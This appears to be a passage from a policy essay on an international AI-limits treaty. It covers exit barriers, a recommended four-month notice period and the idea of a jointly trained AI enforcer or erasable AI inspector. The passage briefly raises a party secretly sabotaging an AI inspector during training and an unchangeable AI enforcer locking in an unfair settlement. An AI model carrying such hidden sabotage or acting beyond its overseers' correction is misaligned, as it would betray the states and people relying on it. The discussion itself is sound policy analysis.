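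A party that left would lose much of its protection from the coalition's measures. It would give up its right to AI infrastructure and risk the "Protective Actions" described earlier, and it might depend on chip licenses that the other parties could stop approving. These barriers should discourage open withdrawal, but they could make secret cheating more attractive by comparison, since a cheat would face the same measures only if caught. They would also be weakest against China and the United States, the two countries that matter most, because the coalition would have to act against one of its own founders.

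Finke would make it easier to leave an AI agreement. Governments' views of AI may change quickly, and Finke argues that a signatory with no acceptable way out is more likely to break the rules. The recommended notice period is four months, which is longer than about 28% of the notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements. Even a legal exit can cause disputes. For example, the United Nations doesn't recognize North Korea's withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons as legitimate.

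Which approach is better depends on why a party would leave. If it mainly fears a holdout, strict barriers to exit could trap it in a worsening position unless the coalition also stopped the holdout. If it is mainly tempted to get ahead of partners who are complying, an easy exit would make the agreement fragile. A treaty could address both cases by letting the parties jointly relax the limits when inspectors confirm that an outsider is close to overtaking them, while keeping heavy penalties for a party that leaves on its own.

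### Could AI enforce the agreement?

Some people hope that advanced AI could eventually become the outside enforcer that governments lack. Rival states might jointly train an AI system, keep it under shared custody and give it the power to punish any state that broke the agreement. If they all trusted the system to follow fixed rules, a holdout could make a binding promise about its behavior after it grew stronger.

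A more modest version would use AI only for inspection. An AI inspector could examine a country's code and data, report whether the country had obeyed the limits, and then be erased along with everything it had seen. This could answer Vaynman and Volpe's objection that inspections reveal too much, without giving an AI control of weapons. Brundage also recommends looking for ways to use AI in verification, so that rapid progress helps inspectors as well as the people they inspect.

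Even an AI inspector would have to be reliable. One side might secretly sabotage it during training, and examining a model's internal workings doesn't yet show how it will behave in every situation. An AI enforcer would need far more trust, because a mistake could start a war. If it were designed so that no government could change it, it could also lock in a settlement that was unfair or that served a few leaders at everyone else's expense.

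Power may also shift before anyone can trust such a system. An AI that could enforce an agreement between great powers would probably have to be about as advanced as the systems that made the agreement necessary. The signatories would have agreed not to build those systems, so the holdout might be the first to have a suitable one, and the signatories would have little reason to accept an enforcer made by the country they feared. They could try to develop one together under an exception to their own limits, but that project might be hard to distinguish from a race. If a trustworthy enforcer were three years away and the last chance to leave safely were two years away, a signatory would have to decide whether to leave before it knew whether the enforcer would work.
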